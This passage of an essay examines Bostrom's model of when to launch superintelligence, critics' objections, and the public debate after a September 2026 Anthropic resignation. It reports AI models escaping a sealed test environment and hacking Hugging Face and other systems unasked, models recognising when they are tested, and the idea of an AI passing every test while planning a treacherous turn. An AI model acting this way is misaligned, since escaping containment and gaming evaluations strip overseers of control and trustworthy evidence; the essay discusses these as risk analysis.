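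The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 33 years today, and 40 years are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18, so the threshold falls to about 44%. Even a life expectancy of a billion years would raise it only to about 45%.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and research cuts this risk by a fraction *g* each year. The risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A person alive today can then expect to live for

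*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁ years.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

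If the risk is already lower than this, the best time is now.

Take an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, with *m*₀ at 2.5%. Then *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 18.6%. The risk takes ln(0.50/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years to fall that far. Bostrom's table of optimal delays gives the same 9.4 years. (A reader found an error elsewhere in the table: for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the delay should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

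In this scenario, waiting is worthwhile at first because it removes a lot of risk. In the first year, the risk drops 5 percentage points, from 50% to 45%. Ordinary causes kill 2.5% of people that year, but only about half of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points. By the tenth year, waiting removes less than 2 points of risk and loses about 2 points to ordinary deaths. A person alive today has a 21% chance of dying before the launch, a 15% chance of dying in it and a 64% chance of getting the long life.

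A wait of nine years is probably too short even by Bostrom's own reasoning. A death rate of 2.5% would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Using the actual rate in the same formula lowers the target risk to about 6% and lengthens the wait to about 20 years. The right answer is somewhere in between, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they age.

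An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), treats the same choice from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. In this model, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else causes extinction first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the rest of the example stays the same, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9%, after about 38 years. A person-affecting view favours an earlier launch because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct. The 38-year delay is still far shorter than the delays in "Astronomical Waste", because waiting carries its own risk of extinction in Binder's model.

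### What moves the date

Bostrom adds complications to the model one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Model | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also discounts future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
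| Also makes life after the launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also gives extra years diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away. A better life after the launch favours a shorter wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk should wait about three and a half years to improve their chances of reaching it. The last row reflects how few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. Ten more years matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390.

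The waits in the table are much less stable if safety research is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the four models give no wait, 29 years, no wait and 4.4 years. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, to 1.7 years in the simplest model if research removes 90% of the risk each year. Nobody knows how fast research reduces the risk, so a government could not work out a launch date from these figures.

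The best date also differs from person to person. In the simplest model, with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Poor or unhappy people also have less to lose. Many ethicists hold that the same help matters more when it goes to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this principle favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick can't wait for the risk to fall.

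Bostrom considers one opposing idea, that someone who has lived about 70 years has had a full life. Young people would then have the most to lose from a disaster, and a longer wait would be best. He thinks this idea confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

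### Swift to harbour

Researchers can't yet study the system they most need to make safe, because nobody has built it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once an AGI exists and researchers can test it and use it in their work. He then expects progress to slow as they run out of easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is already available and the risk of launching it is 50%. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% over the following year and by 5% a year for five years after that. After 1.3 years the risk is 50% × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 26%. Another year would remove only 1.3 percentage points, too little to outweigh the deaths during the delay, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If AGI were instead five years away and people could choose to reach it sooner, the best choice in the model would be to reach it immediately and then pause for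 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The slogan depends on the burst of progress, and the 70% and 25% rates are assumptions. Bostrom's model of safety testing is also surprisingly optimistic, given what he wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so repeated tests soon expose it. But an AI planning the treacherous turn he described in that book would try to pass every test.

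Competition could make the pause impossible. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead time for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement between rivals. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

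Timing the pause would also be difficult. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, writes in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, which hurts you if you grab too early and does its damage if you grab too late. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to time the pause.

Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Enforcement might require a dangerously powerful state, or a temporary halt might become permanent. One reader replied that many of these describe a failed pause. That is a fair answer to people who treat the list as a case against any delay, but supporters of a pause still have to show that theirs would succeed.

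### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader on LessWrong illustrated what this implies with a hypothetical plan to give 3% of people a life expectancy of 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. The simple model gives this plan the same score as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everybody would find the plan monstrous, but the launch looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the plan leaves survivors who can have children.

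Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. The later models include some of what the simple model leaves out. He also thought that going out and killing people might be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers were the same.

This defends the paper against its harshest reading, but the reader had a further point. Launching still comes out ahead in the later models at substantial risks, such as 21% for the 50% case in the last row of the table. Someone who wouldn't kill 21% of humanity to give everyone else a far longer life needs a reason to accept a 21% chance of killing everyone. The moral difference between killing people and letting them die is weaker here than Bostrom suggests, since launching a superintelligence is also a deliberate act.

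Other readers questioned the paper's list of outcomes. In its models, people either die or live much longer, but a few powerful people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The benefits also might not reach everyone. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

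Superintelligence may also not be the only way to extend lives. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years could be no worse for them than waiting ten is now. A critic complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely an anti-ageing breakthrough is.

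### People who want humanity to continue

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Bostrom's comparison to surgery leaves out what the patient wants. Ordinary people, he argued, want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A person-affecting view could count these wishes, because the people who hold them exist now.

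Bostrom answered that people care about their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives gives reasons both to build superintelligence sooner and to wait. He agreed that many people want humanity to survive, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or "all-things-considered endorse" it. He sees it as one of several ethical theories in a "moral parliament", where each theory is given some weight.

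Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He thought public decisions should not be based on a view that is indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. He also thought that earlier generations who followed this view might have gambled away our existence for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on people who might exist in the distant future. That is true, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none.

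A reader calculated how much the best launch date changes if people give even a little weight to future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the simplest model is after eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years. A person alive today would then have a 71% chance of reaching the long life instead of 80%, while humanity's chance of surviving the launch would rise from 81% to 94%. Many people would probably accept that trade, so the case for launching within months depends on ignoring future generations almost completely.

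### Who may take the risk?

The paper dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the conclusion. Häggström had already worried in a 2016 book that politicians might take one of Bostrom's longtermist calculations literally.

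The charge of deniability is only partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and abstract, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also presents the surgery comparison, which is probably the line readers will remember best, as the right one without adding that it suits only the view he is testing.

Häggström's more important objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but people who launched a superintelligence would be putting everyone at risk. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would think it crazy to be offered a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

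Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. The first point is reasonable, but the second is a better argument for improving the process than for ignoring it. Häggström's majority rule also has a problem, since most voters are not dying, and those who are might reasonably object to waiting decades for everybody else to feel ready.

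### Andreessen and Amodei

Some people who fund or run AI companies also argue that delay would cause deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Earlier that year he had dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a "category error", because AI is not alive. That objection does not address Bostrom's argument about goals and means, which does not require a machine to be alive.

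Andreessen could have argued for speed without denying the danger. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once is best if the risk is 5%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, and falls by 10% a year. But waiting is better if the risk is 50%, so someone who wants to rush has to argue about the size of the risk as well as the number of lives that AI might save.

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. If a doubled lifespan gave people now alive an average of 120 more years instead of 40, the simple model's threshold would be two thirds, well below 97%. His 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" covers the dangers of misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, as well as dangers nobody has yet thought of.

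Häggström praises Amodei for writing openly about the dangers but objects to his insistence on pushing ahead. Amodei says that years of work with AI systems have made him sceptical of predicting disaster from theories about machines' goals. Häggström answers that Amodei should explain any specific reasons this experience gives him to expect a good outcome. Häggström also finds the last line of Amodei's essay, "We have no time to lose", alarming from a chief executive who might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else. The line could equally be a call to hurry with precautions.

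## The September 2026 resignation and the public debate that followed

Häggström suspected that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. In September 2026 a very large audience learned that a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction above 10%, and many people were appalled.

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, United States time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. News reports disagree about the date of the announcement. The copy of the post in Hopkins (2026), *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, is stamped 12:04 a.m. Universal Time on 9 September, which was still Tuesday evening in the United States.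 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also dates it to "late Tuesday".

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused people at OpenAI of having "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

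Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 80 minutes later, judging by the timestamps in the two posts' URLs. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his post. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

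Other insiders supported them. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more worried the more senior they were. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

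Within a week, the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Dario Amodei made the call and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it. In June, before the resignation, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had already covered a proposal from Anthropic for the industry to slow down together. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

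### Current models and future ones

Both men were warning about future AI systems, not the ones people were using that week. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low. He was worried about a superintelligence that might result from AI systems improving themselves, which is essentially Good's argument from 1965. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Coxon's warning that "these will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything."

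Coxon told Axios, for its *Scoop* on his equity, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He did describe one present problem, that models now recognise when people are testing them, and called it "just a daily fact" of the job.

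Coverage of Hubinger's estimate lost some of its detail. Maxwell's article gives it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger had written "more than 10%" and attached no such condition. Nolan's report describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% median for losing control of AI in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. But the survey question had no deadline and also covered disempowerment, whereas Hubinger meant that everyone would be dead within ten years. His estimate is therefore much more alarming than the survey's.

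In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), the engineer Jake Gold argued that people who hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" assume it is an expert estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he pointed out that there are no past cases on which to base such an estimate. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't affect Hubinger's other claim, that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger was an expert on that subject, since producing such a plan was part of his job.

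### Why this warning spread

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. The figures in the table come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who resigned | From | When | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
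| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so 100 million views does not mean 100 million people saw it. Still, Coxon's audience was at least 16 times the size of Leike's, although Leike was the better-known researcher.

One proposed cause is that serving employees confirmed what Coxon said. Nolan treats this as the main difference from earlier resignations, and Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". It probably helped, but Hubinger replied so soon that nobody can say how far the post would have spread without him. Insiders had also confirmed the danger before, when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, although Hubinger added a number and a deadline.

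Another possible cause is a series of hacks by AI models over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to PBS, Anthropic also announced that its models had got into real computer systems, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart. Meta later acknowledged a hack too. Nobody had asked the models to do this. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that a sealed test would leak, but he was thinking of a superintelligence, and these systems were much weaker. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's own account shows that it did not know about some of the hacks for weeks.

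After these incidents, employees of the leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reported more than 1,100 signatories, and Nolan more than 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is anger about data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026 at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them, and 77% were worried about electricity rates. In the first three months of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst of it.

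The July letter had over a thousand signatories, some of them far more senior than Coxon. It came after the same hacks and in the same angry summer, but it caused far less alarm. The hacks and the data centres therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they may have been necessary. Coxon's story was also much simpler than the letter's call for "pacing". He wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he had given up his job to write it.

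Coxon was also lucky with his timing, or well prepared. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, notes that *The Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready and that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to amplify the post, which is normal practice, but doubts that anyone expected the result. He suggests that the public was more receptive by September than it had been to earlier warnings.

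The last explanation is that attention drew more attention. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an "availability cascade" from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. In a related process called an information cascade, people copy others because the crowd's opinion seems to outweigh their own evidence.

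Agreement among many people may prove little if they hear one another's opinions before giving their own. Suppose each person privately examines a claim and judges it correctly 60% of the time. They announce their opinions in turn, and each hears the earlier ones. If the first two agree, the third should go along with them even against their own evidence, which is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after that is in the same position and copies too. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The crowd ends up wrong with probability 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31%, compared with 40% for one person alone, so a million people agreeing is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion.

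A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe or dismiss him.

### What politicians did

Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Prime Minister Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement came later that month.

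A ban would stop companies from building a superintelligence at all, while a treaty might only require them to test one first. Cruz's remark did not commit him to any policy.

President Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he published on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as it does in his agreement with China. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

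The accord's promise of an outside audit goes further than California's SB 53, but the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues describe nothing in it that would slow development, although four of the companies' leaders had backed a slowdown about two weeks earlier. On the day he published it, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

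Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the summer's hacks as a reason not to rely on self-policing. Amodei signed but said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

AI had become an election issue before Coxon resigned. In June, the public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent more than $15 million in one congressional primary, for and against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

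In the November midterms, voters passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Tomorrow Together, a group that funds candidates who support regulating AI, won all six races it spent money on. But those candidates may have won for other reasons, especially since Democrats did well almost everywhere. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He expects the new Congress to pass a bill requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it.

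### Attention or opinion?

Attention to extinction clearly rose in September. Whether more people came to believe in the danger is harder to establish.

Three pollsters found that American opinion on data centres went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March, six months before Coxon's post. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". Someone could give that answer because of noise, water use or electricity prices, without having thought about extinction.

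After the election, 56% of voters in one poll said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters said the same about corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). We can't tell from the poll what effect Coxon had, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with and the question combined AI with data centres. Voters worried about electricity bills or human extinction would have given the same answer.

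A proper test would compare how similar groups of people answered the same question about extinction before and after 8 September. Some change is likely, since both the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and Soares's talk at Harvard made people more worried. But neither study shows how long such a change lasts.

### Two mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy of ways AI might kill everyone, won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026. Immediately afterwards he announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he did so because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. His concern predated the alarm in September, as he had published the taxonomy in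 2025.

In early September Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It aims to give AI safety a better theoretical basis, although he thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would do far more good in the short term. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, explains the case for the institute with a calculation. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average, or 0.1% of the world's population. Nobody knows whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, or at all.

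Gowers agreed to join the institute's scientific panel although he had always worried more about climate change. He admits he had avoided reading about extinction because he was afraid of where it would lead. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it.

In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and that it was not clear a machine could have them. He now classes arguments like this as "layer 1", the objections people think of when they first consider a subject. Each has a well-known reply (Russell's coffee robot is one), and there are replies to the replies.

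Several things changed Gowers's attitude between that conversation and his essay of 16 October. Joining the panel made him feel obliged to study the arguments. He learned details of the Hugging Face hack that he found disturbing. A colleague gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he finished within a day and thought better than its reviews had led him to expect. None of this convinced him that extinction was likely, and he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view. He hopes only to persuade readers who dismiss the danger for layer-1 reasons that they need to answer the replies to those reasons.

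Pope Leo XIV had addressed AI before the resignation too, in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May. Its theme is the protection of the human person in the age of AI, a much broader subject than extinction.

### Doubts about self-improvement

Lambert accepts that many people at the leading companies sincerely hold Coxon's views, and he defends Coxon against personal attacks. But he thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up AI research but keeps losing some of the gains. Models are superhuman at mathematics and some kinds of programming, but he considers them weak at intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide how a company uses its computers. His argument is a version of Thorstad's point that one slow stage can delay all the others.

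He also thinks that people at these companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He grants that they have repeatedly been right about AI's progress, but thinks they could still be wrong about what comes next.

One reader answered that the Hugging Face hack showed a loss of control without any self-improvement. Lambert had described such agents as trying to complete the task people gave them in unexpected ways, and he saw this as good news because they were still roughly following instructions. The reader replied that following instructions is not enough, since somebody will eventually give a system bad ones. Wiener made the same objection in 1960. The reader's argument is stronger, but a hack that companies could stop and investigate falls far short of a permanent loss of control.

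### Was it marketing?

The science writer Philip Ball made a broader attack on 7 October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry imposed the story of machines destroying humanity. In his view, technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and AI seems dangerous in this myth because its makers are geniuses. Journalists then assume that the people who build the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, complained similarly about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

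Ball is right that journalists asked too little about what Coxon and Hubinger could know. Training a model does not teach anyone how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one. But he has the order of events backwards. The warnings are decades older than the companies, which took them up from the people who first gave them and brought them to a far larger audience.

Others made the more specific accusation that Hubinger's post was advertising. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October at a value of nearly $2 trillion. Investors might take a warning that the company's product could end the world as a sign that the product was very powerful.

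The charge fits Coxon badly. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He did keep his shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own sale at a reported value of more than $1 trillion. He could still profit if fear raised the price of every AI company. But he had just publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his shares could lose much of their value if governments acted on his warning.

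A commercial motive is harder to rule out for Hubinger, because he still works for a company that was about to sell shares. But his post was an odd way to promote the company. Boasting that a product is dangerously powerful might attract investors, while admitting that the company has no plan for controlling it invites regulation and lawsuits. Coxon also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If that is true, the companies' public statements have been playing down the danger.

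A company could still benefit from a warning that its employees sincerely meant. Chen's article reports a worry that the largest laboratories will end up writing safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This worry repeats the 2023 charge of regulatory capture. On 24 November, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Anthropic was going public and, in its headline, that critics were accusing the company of recklessness.
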